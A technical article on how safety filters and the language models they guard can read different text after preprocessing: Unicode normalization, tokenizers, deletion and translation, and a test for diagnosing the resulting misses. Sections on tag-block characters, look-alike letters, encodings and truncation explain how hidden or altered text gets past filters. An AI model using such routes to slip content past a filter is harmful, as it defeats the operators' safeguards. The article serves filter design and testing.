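# Preprocessing differentials between safety filters and the language models they guard

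## How a safety filter and a language model read the same prompt

A safety filter is a classifier or a set of rules that reads a prompt and decides whether it may reach a language model, called the target model. Companies that run chatbots and other assistants often use the two together. This arrangement depends on the filter judging the same text that the target model reads. However, software between the user and the model rewrites prompts in small ways, such as swapping unusual letters for ordinary ones, deleting invisible characters, decoding or translating, and it can do this for one component and not the other. A deployment has a preprocessing differential if the filter and the target model end up with different texts from the same input.

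### One prompt from arrival to answer

Suppose a user types "Is there a café near the office?" into a company's assistant. The question reaches the server as bytes, which the server turns into characters. These characters are the raw text, the input before any component has changed it.

The application may then rewrite the text, for example by trimming stray spaces or replacing a typographic variant of a letter with the plain letter. Any such step is a normalizer, and its output is normalized text. A deployment can have no normalizers or half a dozen, added by different people for different reasons, some of which (search, logging) are unrelated to safety.

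The filter reads some version of the question and returns a verdict, typically a score that the application compares with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the application refuses to answer. Otherwise, it inserts the question into a prompt template, which also contains the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and markers that show where each part begins. A tokenizer then splits the filled template into numbered units, and the target model computes its answer from those units rather than from the characters themselves.

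Real deployments don't always follow this order. Some run the filter and the model in parallel and withhold the answer if the filter flags the prompt. The text also doesn't always come from the user. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses the example of an assistant that summarizes incoming email, where the text that needs checking comes from the sender.

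### What a filter is, and why it is a separate model

The crudest filter is a list of forbidden words. Two other designs are common. An encoder classifier is a small neural network that reads a passage and outputs a label or a score. A guard language model is a text generator like the target model, but usually smaller. It receives the conversation wrapped in instructions about what to look for, then writes its verdict.

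Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is an encoder. According to its model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, it comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). It labels a prompt "malicious" if the text explicitly tries to override instructions that a developer or user has already given, and "benign" otherwise, whether or not the subject is dangerous. Meta also publishes Llama Guard, a guard language model. According to Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Llama Guard needs a specific prompt structure around the text, while Prompt Guard takes a bare string.

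Developers train target models to refuse harmful requests, but a separate filter has advantages. It can be fast, which matters because every prompt passes through it, including the great majority that are harmless. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard model takes 92.4 milliseconds per 512-token passage on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller takes 19.3. A separate filter can also stay in use when the model it guards is replaced. AWS, for example, sells a filtering service, Bedrock Guardrails, that works across many models, including some that other providers host. A classifier that can only output one of two labels is also somewhat safer because it holds no conversation for an attacker to derail, though people can still craft inputs that it mislabels, as Meta acknowledges in its model card.

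A drawback of using a separate filter is that it has its own tokenizer and training data, and often its own code for preparing text. Nobody is required to keep that code consistent with the target model's.

### Code points and tokens

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard nearly all modern software uses, gives each character a number called a code point, written as "U+" followed by a hexadecimal value. The letter "a" is U+0061.

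A single visible character may consist of more than one code point. The "é" in "café" can be written as one code point, U+00E9, or as a plain "e" followed by U+0301, an accent that combines with the letter before it. The two versions of "café" look alike on screen, but the first has four code points and the second has five, so a program that compares them by code point will treat them as different. A rule that searches for the first version will not find the second unless an earlier step has converted both to the same form.

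Language models add another layer of preprocessing, tokenization, which *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of whole words, word fragments and single characters. It splits the input into pieces from that vocabulary, called tokens, each with an integer ID. The model uses each ID to look up a vector, which is a list of numbers, and these vectors are its only input.

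A tokenizer's vocabulary is learned from training text. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with small symbols, merges the pair that most often appears side by side in the text into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare words are split into pieces, so one tokenizer may have "dogs" as a single token where another has "dog" and "s". Altıntaş and colleagues compared vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

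Tokenizers also differ in how they handle characters missing from their vocabulary. Some encode each one as a short run of byte tokens, which can represent any Unicode character. Others replace every such character with the same "unknown" token, so the model cannot tell them apart.

To test how much the tokenizer affects a model's behavior, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, data mix, training budget and starting values, but different tokenizers. They then asked the models easy questions in five languages, both in clean form and with the kinds of alteration that real users introduce, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". The models' robustness to these alterations varied with the tokenizer, and all of them did badly with unusual Unicode formatting. The study used general-knowledge, arithmetic and science questions and models of about a billion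 parameters, so its results are not direct evidence about safety filters. But they are a reason to doubt that two models with different tokenizers will interpret the same string in the same way.

Splitting text into tokens does not by itself change the text, but some tokenizers apply a built-in normalizer first.

### The four Unicode normalization forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), an annex to the Unicode standard, defines four ways of rewriting a string so that equivalent strings become identical. It uses two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence holds between sequences that represent the same character and should always look the same, like the two spellings of "é". Compatibility equivalence is looser and links characters that share an identity but may look different, such as "¼" and "1/4", or the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting and ordinary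 letters.

All four forms first take characters apart. NFD and NFC use only the canonical mappings, while NFKD and NFKC also use the compatibility mappings. (The K stands for compatibility, because C already stood for composition.) The algorithm then sorts any accents into a fixed order. NFD and NFKD stop there, but NFC and NFKC also recombine letters and accents wherever a combined character exists.

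| Form | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | Takes canonical equivalents apart | "é" (U+00E9) becomes "e" plus a combining accent (U+0301) |
| NFC | Takes them apart, then recombines | "e" plus a combining accent becomes "é" (U+00E9) |
| NFKD | Takes compatibility equivalents apart too | The ligature "ﬃ" (U+FB03) becomes "f", "f", "i", and "é" splits as under NFD |
| NFKC | Does the same, then recombines letters and accents | The full-width "Ａ" (U+FF21) becomes "A", and "é" ends up as one code point |

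If the user's question contained "office" written with the ligature, NFC would keep the ligature and NFKC would replace it with separate letters. NFKC never converts the letters of an ordinary "office" into a ligature.

Plain ASCII text (unaccented English letters, digits, common punctuation) passes through all four normalization forms unchanged, so an operator who tests only on simple English cannot tell whether a normalizer is running. Each form is also idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing. But the Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalized strings may produce one that is not normalized. For example, if the first ends in "a" and the second begins with a combining circumflex, NFC would combine the two characters into "â". An application joins strings whenever it fills a prompt template, so normalizing the pieces separately does not guarantee that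 the full prompt is normalized.

The Consortium also warns against applying NFKC and NFKD blindly, because they erase distinctions that some legitimate text needs.

### Look-alikes, invisible characters and the tag block

NFKC merges variants of the same character, but not different characters that look the same. The Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) and the Latin "a" (U+0061) are indistinguishable in most fonts, yet no normalization form turns one into the other. Unicode keeps such letters separate deliberately. A draft of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* (2010) uses the Greek omicron and the Latin "o" to explain that older encodings already kept lookalike letters apart, and that these letters often behave differently, for instance when software changes their case.

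A different standard, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), describes how to detect look-alike strings by reducing each string to a "skeleton" and comparing the skeletons. In the core procedure, a program converts the string to NFD, removes characters that normally have no visible form, replaces each remaining character with a representative of its look-alike group, and applies NFD again. The Latin word "scope" and a string of five Cyrillic letters that resembles it get the same skeleton. The Consortium says that skeletons are not for display.

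*confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a blog post by the programmer paultendo, reports that the look-alike replacement table covers about 6,565 characters and gives a different result from NFKC for 31 of them. Folding can mean replacing a character with either a standard equivalent or a look-alike, so a developer who says "we fold the input" could be referring to NFKC or the table. Look-alike folding also needs a direction. Latin letters in a Russian word should be replaced with Cyrillic ones, and Cyrillic letters in an English word with Latin ones.

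*Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's core standard, describes several zero-width characters, which take up no room in the text, and their legitimate uses. The zero-width space marks where a line may break in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring letters connect, which matters in Persian and in many Indian scripts. The word joiner prevents a line break. Readers cannot see these characters, but each is a code point like any other, so inserting one in the middle of "office" means that the string no longer contains those six letters in a row.

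The tag block, from U+E0000 to U+E007F, holds 97 characters, most of them invisible counterparts of ASCII characters. Unicode added them so that software could label the language of a passage, deprecated them because this proved complicated and unnecessary, and later revived them for emoji. The flag of England, for example, is encoded as a black flag, tag letters that spell a region code, and a closing tag. Since tag letters mirror ASCII, they can also spell whole sentences that human readers can't see. AWS reports that language models can read these sentences and act on them, so the block is a known way to get text past a filter.

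NFKC normalization does not remove tag characters. According to trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*, they have no compatibility decomposition, so NFKC has nothing to replace them with. trackr.live is a minor security blog, but the official skeleton procedure supports this explanation, since it lists the removal of invisible characters as a separate step after normalization. AWS's sample code also deletes tag characters explicitly, identifying them by their code point range. An operator who uses NFKC and wants these hidden characters removed therefore has to delete them separately.

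### Other ways of rewriting a prompt

Besides Unicode changes, the rewriting can include lowercasing and whitespace removal. Developers lowercase text, turning "Office" into "office", so that a rule needs only one spelling of each word. Whitespace removal ranges from collapsing a double space to deleting every space, which turns "ice cream" into "icecream".

Decoding turns encoded text back into plain letters. For example, it turns "caf%C3%A9", the form the word takes in a web address, into "café". AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists base64, hexadecimal and Morse code as other encodings a filter may have to handle. Decoded text can itself contain encoded text, so a filter's developers have to choose how many layers to decode.

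Translation changes a prompt the most. If a filter was trained mainly on English, its operator may first translate a Turkish prompt into English, so the filter classifies the translator's wording. Assistants that read web pages or email routinely convert HTML to text. Converters strip the markup, but they differ in whether they keep comments, image descriptions or text that the page's styling hides.

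Developers usually pick these steps one at a time. The sample pipeline in *Confusable Detection*, a documentation page for the text-cleaning library disarm, has separate settings for NFKC, look-alike characters and letter case. Whoever builds the deployment also chooses whether each step runs before both components, so that the filter and the target model receive its output, or on a copy that only one of them receives.

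## What counts as a preprocessing differential

Let x be the raw text of a prompt. The filter path f is everything that rewrites x before the filter classifies it, and the model path m is everything that rewrites x before the target model reads it. The filter receives f(x) and returns a verdict V(f(x)), either "pass" or "block". The application uses that verdict to decide what to do, but the model receives m(x). A preprocessing differential exists for x whenever f(x) and m(x) differ.

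The strings are compared code point by code point. Each path ends where the tokenizer starts to split the string, so it includes any normalizer built into the tokenizer. Text that the prompt template adds is not part of m(x).

A deployment can rewrite prompts heavily without creating a differential, as long as the filter and the model both receive the rewritten text. A small step applied on only one path, such as NFKC on the model path, creates a differential only for the prompts it changes.

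Research on filters usually leaves this distinction out. *ProGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model for text and images, uses a single symbol for the query rather than separate ones for the guard and the target model. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) likewise defines prompt moderation on a single user prompt. This simplification is sensible for comparing classifiers, but an evaluation that passes x straight to the filter measures V(x), so it cannot detect errors that arise because a deployed filter and its model receive different texts.

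### Misses and false blocks

Many differentials are harmless. A differential leads to an error only if the filter's verdict differs from the right one. Let J(m(x)) be the verdict of a judge who knows the operator's rules and examines exactly the text that the model receives, including invisible characters. A miss occurs when V(f(x)) is "pass" but J(m(x)) is "block", and a false block is the reverse. In practice, human reviewers or a larger model supply J, and they can disagree about borderline prompts.

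Suppose a museum doesn't want its visitor assistant to give advice on polishing antiques, so it adds a filter that blocks any text containing "polish" in ordinary lower-case letters. The filter path only converts the text to lower case, while the model path only applies NFKC, which replaces full-width letters with ordinary ones.

| Raw text x | Filter receives f(x) | Model receives m(x) | V(f(x)) | J(m(x)) | V(m(x)) |
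|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What time do you open? | what time do you open? | What time do you open? | pass | pass | pass |
| How do I ｐｏｌｉｓｈ silver? | how do i ｐｏｌｉｓｈ silver? | How do I polish silver? | pass | block | block |
| Who are the best Polish painters? | who are the best polish painters? | Who are the best Polish painters? | block | pass | pass |
| How do I make silver shine? | how do i make silver shine? | How do I make silver shine? | pass | block | pass |

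All four questions produce a differential, since only the filter's copy loses its capital letters. This doesn't affect the result for the question about opening hours. The question about how to polish silver is a miss, because the visitor typed "polish" in full-width letters, which can happen with a Japanese keyboard. The filter doesn't find its forbidden word, but the model receives a plain question about polishing. The question about Polish painters is a false block, because lower-casing turns a nationality into the forbidden word. The question about making silver shine is also a miss, but because the curators' rule is too crude, not because of preprocessing.

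### The substitution test

The last column of the table shows how to test whether preprocessing caused an error. The tester gives the filter m(x) in place of f(x) and changes nothing else. If the miss disappears, preprocessing caused it; otherwise the classifier is at fault, because it fails even on the text the model reads. The same test works for false blocks. The museum's filter blocks the full-width question once it receives "polish" in ordinary letters, and it passes the question about Polish painters once it receives the capital P. It still passes the question about making silver shine, so the classifier caused that miss.

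Since the prompt, the classifier and the threshold stay the same, a change in the verdict must come from the change in the text. If f(x) = m(x), the text is the same and the verdict cannot change. The exception is a guard language model that samples its answers, since it may give different verdicts on identical text. The tester should switch sampling off or repeat the test several times.

A normalizer inside the filter's tokenizer makes the test harder to run. Some encoder classifiers have tokenizers that lower-case everything. If the museum used one, the tester could submit "Polish", but the classifier would still receive "polish", and the false block would remain. The tester would then blame the classifier, although lower-casing was the cause. To avoid this, the tester has to switch off the built-in step first. That won't help if the filter's vocabulary contains no capital letters, because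 the filter then cannot read m(x) unchanged.

Single results can also mislead when the filter outputs a score. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the filter scores f(x) at 0.49 and m(x) at 0.51. The miss disappears, so according to the test, preprocessing caused it. But the filter was nearly undecided about both texts, and almost any trivial edit might have had the same effect. Scores of 0.05 and 0.95 would be much better evidence.

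The test is also useful on prompts that the filter currently judges correctly. Some of those verdicts may become wrong when the filter receives m(x), which would mean that the filter path has been helping, and testing only the misses would not reveal this.

### Filters that have never met text like m(x)

A classifier may not have been trained on any text like m(x). Suppose a developer normalizes all of a filter's training text and puts the same normalizer on the filter path, while the target model receives raw text. The substitution test then runs the filter on raw text, which was absent from its training data.

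In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter. They built a detector of AI-written text and separately varied whether they normalized its training text and whether they normalized the text it had to classify. Their normalizer replaces look-alike letters, deletes invisible characters and collapses extra spaces, among other steps. The test passages came from RAID, a benchmark that includes deliberately altered text. The table gives the share of AI-written passages that the detector caught at a threshold where it wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

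| Training text | Text to classify | AI-written passages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalized | 96.57% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.52% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.48% |

After training on normalized text, the detector did about 15 percentage points worse on raw passages than on normalized ones. Mady and colleagues trace this to the training data. RAID contains altered copies of each article, and normalization completely undoes three of the twelve kinds of alteration, making those copies identical to the original. Deduplication then removes them, which leaves the detector without examples of these alterations. In a sample of 1,892 rows, only 1,223 distinct texts remained.

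With a filter like this one, the miss would often remain in the substitution test. That result would show that the classifier cannot judge m(x) as it stands, but not that its design cannot work or that the choice of preprocessing played no part, since the same design caught 93.78% of raw passages after training on raw text. If a miss remains and the training data contained nothing like m(x), the tester should retrain or fine-tune the filter on such text and repeat the test. The drop may differ in size between AI-written text and unsafe prompts, but normalizing any training set that contains altered copies will remove examples in the same way.

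A filter can also flag an attack only because the text is unfamiliar, since some classifiers give high scores to harmless text that differs from their training data. Meta changed the training objective of Prompt Guard 2 to reduce these false alarms. On a private English test set, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, the larger model catches 97.5% of attacks, compared with 21.2% for the previous version. Meta credits the new objective for the improvement.

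A tester can check for such false alarms by sending the filter harmless prompts in the same form as m(x). If m(x) contains leftover HTML tags, for instance, the tester can put the same tags around "What time do you open?" If the filter blocks that too, its blocking of m(x) is not evidence that it detected forbidden content.

### Disagreements that are not preprocessing differentials

A filter can wrongly pass a prompt even when f(x) = m(x), for example because the target model has knowledge that the filter lacks. Suppose the museum also wants to block questions about eating in the galleries, and a visitor asks, "Can I makan here?" "Makan" is Malay for "eat" and common in Singapore English. The model can interpret the question, but a filter trained mainly on British and American text may not be able to. Both components received the same string, so the substitution test changes nothing and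 the filter still misses the prompt.

*LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a moderation classifier for Singapore. In one demonstration, a prompt with local slang and acronyms draws unsafe content from a language model and gets past OpenAI's general moderation classifier, but LionGuard 2 flags it. Some gaps in understanding between a small filter and the model it guards may be impossible to close. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reject certain harmful prompts.

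Encoded text involves a preprocessing differential when a component decodes it on only one path. If the application decodes "caf%C3%A9" to "café" only on the model path, f(x) and m(x) differ. If the filter and the model both receive "caf%C3%A9" and only the model can interpret it as "café", there is no differential, and the filter fails because it cannot interpret the encoding. An operator could solve this by decoding the text only on the filter path, which would create a differential on purpose. A differential is therefore not always a mistake, but this one carries a risk, because two prompts that the model reads differently can become identical once decoded for the filter.

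The filter may also read less of the conversation than the model. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Suppose a visitor pastes in a 1,500-token letter about a family heirloom and asks in the last line how to polish it. A filter that keeps only the first 512 tokens never reads the question. Truncation and lower-casing both change the text the filter reads, but they give different results in the substitution test. Giving the filter the whole of m(x) doesn't fix truncation, because the same window cuts it again.

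Meta advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. The letter would need at least three segments. Splitting can still lose context, because a sentence may straddle a boundary, and a question about "the treatment" may depend on a definition several segments earlier. Overlapping the segments helps with split sentences but not with distant definitions. *Safety Reconstructed* separates the text being judged from the context the guard uses to interpret it. This design could let a guard read earlier turns of a conversation without scoring them again.

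Finally, the filter and the model may split the same string into different tokens, such as "polish" for one and "pol" and "ish" for the other. This is not a preprocessing differential, because the strings are identical. If the filter misses a question about polishing for this reason, giving it m(x) does not help, because its tokenizer still splits the string the same way. A different tokenizer or more training might help. Meta modified Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer to resist fragmented tokens and inserted whitespace.

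The difference between preprocessing and tokenization is small when the filter's tokenizer replaces characters with "unknown" tokens, because the filter then loses almost as much information as if an earlier step had deleted them. By the definition above, this is still a tokenization problem, because f(x) still contained the characters when it reached the tokenizer.

### Precedents in network security

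Security researchers studied a similar mismatch in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system looks for signs of attack in copies of the packets travelling to a company's computers. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that such a system has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet. If the prediction is wrong, the two assemble different messages from the same traffic.

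Ptacek and Newsham used "insertion" for cases in which the monitor accepts a packet that the host rejects. In their illustration, the monitor's copy of a message contains an extra letter X that the host never accepts. "Evasion" is the reverse, in which the monitor rejects a packet that the host accepts, so its copy lacks a letter A that the host's copy contains. Both have counterparts in prompt filters, and either can cause a miss. In the counterpart of insertion, f(x) keeps an invisible character that the model path deletes. In the counterpart of evasion, the filter path strips an HTML comment that the model then reads.

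All four commercial monitors that Ptacek and Newsham tested were vulnerable to both insertion and evasion. Making a monitor stricter about what it accepts reduces insertion but allows evasion, so the monitor has to behave like the host. For the same reason, cleaning the filter's copy thoroughly cannot replace agreement between f and m.

Some of the mismatches were easy to repair, because the monitor had a plain bug, such as failing to verify a checksum. Others were what Ptacek and Newsham called ambiguous, meaning that the monitor could not reach the right conclusion about a packet without a second source of information. When two fragments of a message overlapped, for instance, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while Linux preferred the newer data in some cases. A monitor without information about the host's operating system had no way to work out which message the host had assembled.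 (Network engineers later built traffic normalizers, which rewrite packets so that the monitor and the host have less room to disagree.)

The operator of a prompt filter is usually in a better position than the 1998 monitor, because an operator who runs both paths can log m(x) and compare it with f(x). But a company that sells a filter to many customers is in much the same position as the monitor, because it does not know what each customer's model path does.

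*CWE-436* calls the general problem "interpretation conflict" and lists Ptacek and Newsham's paper as its first example. It is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry covers cases in which product A handles inputs or steps differently from product B and acts incorrectly because it relies on wrong assumptions about B. If A is the filter and B is the target model with its path, this definition includes misses and false blocks caused by preprocessing, but not harmless differentials.

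The parent category, CWE-435, covers bad interactions between components that each behave correctly. That fits the museum case, where lower-casing and NFKC are both reasonable and only the combination fails. MITRE advises checking whether a more specific entry fits better. Two candidates are CWE-437, an incomplete model of endpoint features, and CWE-1471, an insufficiently controlled parser differential.

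A parser is code that turns input into a structure a program can use, and a parser differential is a disagreement between two parsers about the same input. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith found that many real cases don't fit their simple initial model, in which two parsers accept the same valid input but build different structures from it. In a 2020 vulnerability in products from the networking company F5, two web servers converted an address to different standard forms. The front server checked its own version and forwarded the request, and the back server acted on another version. Ali and Smith therefore recommend comparing the intermediate forms that programs produce, as well as the final structures. Comparing f(x) with m(x) applies the same idea to prompts.

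Their category is broader than a preprocessing differential because it also includes truncation and cases where two programs build the same structure but interpret it differently. In one such case, at the software platform GitLab, the front server ignored a header that the server behind it obeyed. For a prompt filter, these would be problems of missing context and missing knowledge.

### No specification for reading text

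Two parsers for the same file format are at least meant to follow the same specification. Language-theoretic security, an approach to software security, depends on having such a specification. Momot, Bratus and colleagues argue in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* that developers should define acceptable input with an explicit grammar, keep that grammar simple, and reject anything that does not conform before the program acts on it.

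Keeping the grammar simple can make it possible to prove that two parsers agree. An algorithm can decide whether two deterministic context-free grammars describe the same language, but no algorithm can do this for all context-free grammars. Developers can sometimes avoid the question by sharing code. In the Android Master Key bugs, the code that verified an app's signature and the code that installed the app read the same package differently, and the eventual fix included using one parser for both.

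Momot and colleagues add that equivalent parsers are impossible if the input language itself has no clear definition. The analogy with language models fails here because a language model has no grammar of valid prompts. It accepts misspellings, unfinished sentences and mixtures of languages, and users expect sensible answers to all of them, so rejecting all irregular input would make it useless. No document specifies how a given model will interpret a sentence, and that interpretation can change when the operator replaces the model. Most filters are also neural networks and lack such a specification too.

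Ptacek and Newsham could say a monitor was wrong to ignore checksums, because network protocols define what a checksum is for. No protocol defines how a filter should interpret "Can I makan here?", so a tester can only compare the filter's verdict with J, which rests on human judgement.

The analogy still holds for f and m themselves. Lower-casing, NFKC and deletion are programs with exact definitions, so an operator can check whether the two paths produce the same string from a given prompt, and in simple cases can prove it for every prompt. Machine translation is an exception because a neural translator has no exact specification and its output may vary from run to run. This is why the differential is defined in terms of strings. A definition based on what the filter and the model understand would count every gap in a filter's knowledge as a preprocessing differential, and an operator would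 have no exact way to check for one.

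## When only the filter reads the normalized text

Developers can deliberately create a differential by normalizing a copy of the prompt for the filter and sending the original to the target model. In the notation above, f rewrites x, while m(x) = x. Developers have good reasons to choose this design, but a normalizer can turn a harmless prompt and a forbidden one into the same text, and no classifier that sees only that text can tell them apart.

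### The case for a separate copy

If the museum applies NFKC only to the filter's copy of the text, the filter catches the full-width question about polishing silver that it missed before. One rule then covers a word and its typographic variants. A trained classifier also benefits, because its training data no longer has to include every variant. The model still receives exactly what each visitor typed.

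The documentation of translit, a Python library that converts text between scripts, recommends this separation. It describes a guardrail path, which prepares text for comparison with a policy, and an ingestion path, which prepares documents for a search index. Neither path is meant to prepare prompts for the model itself because, according to the developers, a multilingual model handles the original script better than any conversion of it.

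In eight steps, the guardrail path applies NFKC, removes stacked accents and text-direction controls, replaces emoji with words, strips the remaining accents, replaces look-alike characters, folds case, deletes control and zero-width characters, and collapses whitespace. The output is a key, which the application compares with its policy.

The key can be unreadable when only the filter uses it, because the garbling can then affect only the filter's verdict. In an example from the documentation, this path turns "Москва", the Russian for Moscow, into "mocĸвa", a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters that isn't a word in any language. A list of forbidden words still works if the operator puts it through the same steps, since both copies of the word become "mocĸвa" and match. A trained classifier would do worse, because "mocĸвa" probably wasn't in its training data. If the application sent the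 key to the model, a visitor asking about icons from Moscow might get a confused answer.

A false alarm can still deny a visitor the whole answer, so the design works best with a filter that rarely raises one. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) measured this effect for Prompt Guard 2 on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks while some tool outputs contain hostile instructions. Prompt Guard only scanned the messages, so it could disrupt a harmless session only by flagging it. The share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 47.0%, and the share of successful attacks fell from 17.6% to 7.5%. The recordings contained only one style of attack, so the reduction in successful attacks may not hold for other styles.

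### What the model receives in published designs

The first version of Prompt Guard had a weakness involving extra spaces. DragonHPC, which makes software for running Python programs across many processors, documents a workaround in *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*. This helper class removes spaces that break up larger tokens, a step DragonHPC calls a hotfix.

The cleaning step is on by default in the class's scoring functions. These functions return probabilities or scores but not the cleaned text, so the model receives the original unless the developer calls the cleaning function separately and forwards its output. A developer who loads Prompt Guard without the helper, or switches the step off, loses the protection.

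For version 2, Meta moved the defense into the classifier's tokenizer, so developers don't have to call it separately. Meta's model card gives the purpose of the change but not its mechanism, which determines whether there is a differential. If the tokenizer deletes whitespace before splitting the text, the deletion is part of the filter path and f(x) differs from x. If it only splits the same string differently, f(x) = x and there is no differential. The model card also doesn't report how much the new tokenizer contributes by itself, since the published scores reflect new training data and a new training objective as well.

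In either case the change affects only the filter. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a travel-planning agent that reads web pages. Prompt Guard scans each page, and the application drops flagged pages from the agent's context. If the scan finds nothing, the page's text enters the context, and they give no indication that Prompt Guard's normalized version replaces it.

Translation is a much larger change. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that first translates any non-English prompt into English. A tokenizer that ignores capitalization then splits the translation into tokens and cuts it off after 64. The system compares the prompt with stored examples of harmful and safe prompts and runs two classifiers, one trained on attacks and one general-purpose. It combines the three results into a score and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

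The published algorithm labels a prompt "harmful" or "benign" but does not specify which text goes to the target model after a "benign" verdict. If the application forwards the original, every non-English prompt produces a differential. If it forwards the translation, the translator creates no differential, but the model responds to wording the user did not write. The 64-token limit almost certainly applies only to the filter, since few assistants could work with prompts that short.

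The algorithm also sends the human reviewer the English translation. A reviewer who reads only that version can correct the classifiers' mistakes but not the translator's.

Hasan and colleagues report that the filter missed one of the 24,145 harmful prompts in their main test set. The missed prompt used look-alike characters, which the system has no step to resolve. They acknowledge that translation may lose a prompt's intent if the prompt is in a low-resource language or mixes several languages. With GPT-4o as the target model, the detection rate was 97.5% in Arabic and 99.1% in English. With Mistral 7B, it was 94.3% in Arabic and 96.5% in English. Translation may explain part of the gap between languages, but these figures can't isolate its effect. The English rates also differ between the two models, although a filter that reads only prompts should do equally well whichever model it guards.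 Either the test prompts differed or the system also judged the models' answers.

### The collision argument

Two raw texts collide if a normalizer turns both into the same text. Suppose x and y collide on the filter path, so f(x) = f(y) = z, and the operator's rules allow x but forbid y. Then, since m(x) = x and m(y) = y, J(x) is "pass" and J(y) is "block".

The filter receives z in both cases, and its verdict depends only on what it receives, so V(f(x)) = V(z) = V(f(y)). Passing z misses y and blocking z falsely blocks x, so the filter makes at least one error, whatever V is. A larger classifier, more training data or a different threshold can change which error occurs but cannot prevent both. The model receives x or y itself, so it still has the information that f removed.

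Suppose the museum blocks questions about polishing and about food and drink. Each row below shows an allowed and a forbidden question that collide.

| Step on the filter path | Allowed question x | Forbidden question y | What the filter reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-casing | Can you recommend a Polish guide? | Can you recommend a polish guide? | can you recommend a polish guide? |
| Accent removal | Can I try the pâte in the ceramics room? | Can I try the pâté in the ceramics room? | Can I try the pate in the ceramics room? |
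| Decoding | Why does the map say caf%C3%A9? | Why does the map say café? | Why does the map say café? |
| Translation | ¿Dónde están las gafas? | ¿Dónde están los vasos? | Where are the glasses? |

The first visitor wants a guide from Poland, and the second wants a guide to polishing. "Pâte" is the clay mixture potters use to make porcelain, while "pâté" is food. The visitor who types "caf%C3%A9" is reporting a garbled label rather than asking about refreshments. English uses "glasses" for both "gafas" (spectacles) and "vasos" (drinking glasses).

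The model can tell the questions in each pair apart, though it may not always do so. Many people type without capitals, and if a visitor asks for "a polish guide" but means a Polish one, the raw text is already ambiguous and no preprocessing would resolve it.

If the filter also reads earlier turns of the conversation, z stands for everything it receives, and two prompts collide only if the rest of its input is also the same. For example, a visitor's earlier remark about learning the language could show which guide they want even after lower-casing.

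Operators want many of these collisions. For example, NFKC merges ordinary and full-width "polish" so that the filter treats them alike. A filter that reads only f(x) can be right about every prompt if and only if J gives the same verdict to all raw texts whenever f merges them. If J gives two merged texts different verdicts, the filter must get one wrong, as shown above. When the condition holds, a perfect filter exists in principle, because it can assign each z the verdict that its raw texts share, but a real classifier may not be able to learn all those verdicts.

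When only the filter reads the normalized text, a developer can judge each folding step by its effect on the filter. Some normalizers replace digits with similar-looking letters to catch words written partly in numerals. translit leaves digits alone because the replacement corrupts version numbers, quantities and model names such as "gpt-4o". A filter reading the corrupted text could not tell some numbers from words.

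When a collision is unavoidable, the operator has to weigh misses against false blocks. Suppose that 1,000 visitors send questions that all become "can you recommend a polish guide?", and 10 of them want advice on polishing. Passing all the questions causes 10 misses, and blocking them all causes 990 false blocks. Blocking is the better choice only if one miss does more harm than 99 false blocks. A filter that answered at random would sometimes give different verdicts on two questions that normalize to the same text, but only by luck, and its expected harm would never be lower than that of the better fixed choice.

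### Why deletion is the worst case

Folding replaces characters and decoding converts the content to another form, but deletion leaves nothing in place of what it removes. The text the filter receives after deletion could have come from a raw text with any number of deleted characters, and those characters can carry a message of their own.

The question "What time do you open?" has 22 characters, 17 of them letters. Lower-casing merges 2^17 = 131,072 ways of capitalizing it, nearly all of which mean the same thing. If the filter path instead deletes the 97 characters of the tag block, it merges all texts that differ only in those characters. There are C(n + k, k) × 97^k ways to add k tag characters to a text with n visible characters, where C(n + k, k) counts the possible positions. With n = 22 and k = 3, this comes to about 2.1 billion. Because k has no limit, infinitely many raw texts collide.

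Most of these texts are gibberish, but deletion is still dangerous because some language models can read tag characters, as AWS has reported. One of the colliding texts contains the question about opening hours followed by an invisible question about polishing silver. The filter reads only the first question, but the model receives both. The filter could block the second only by blocking everyone who asks when the museum opens. No operator would accept that, so in practice the filter passes every prompt in the group, whatever the invisible part contains.

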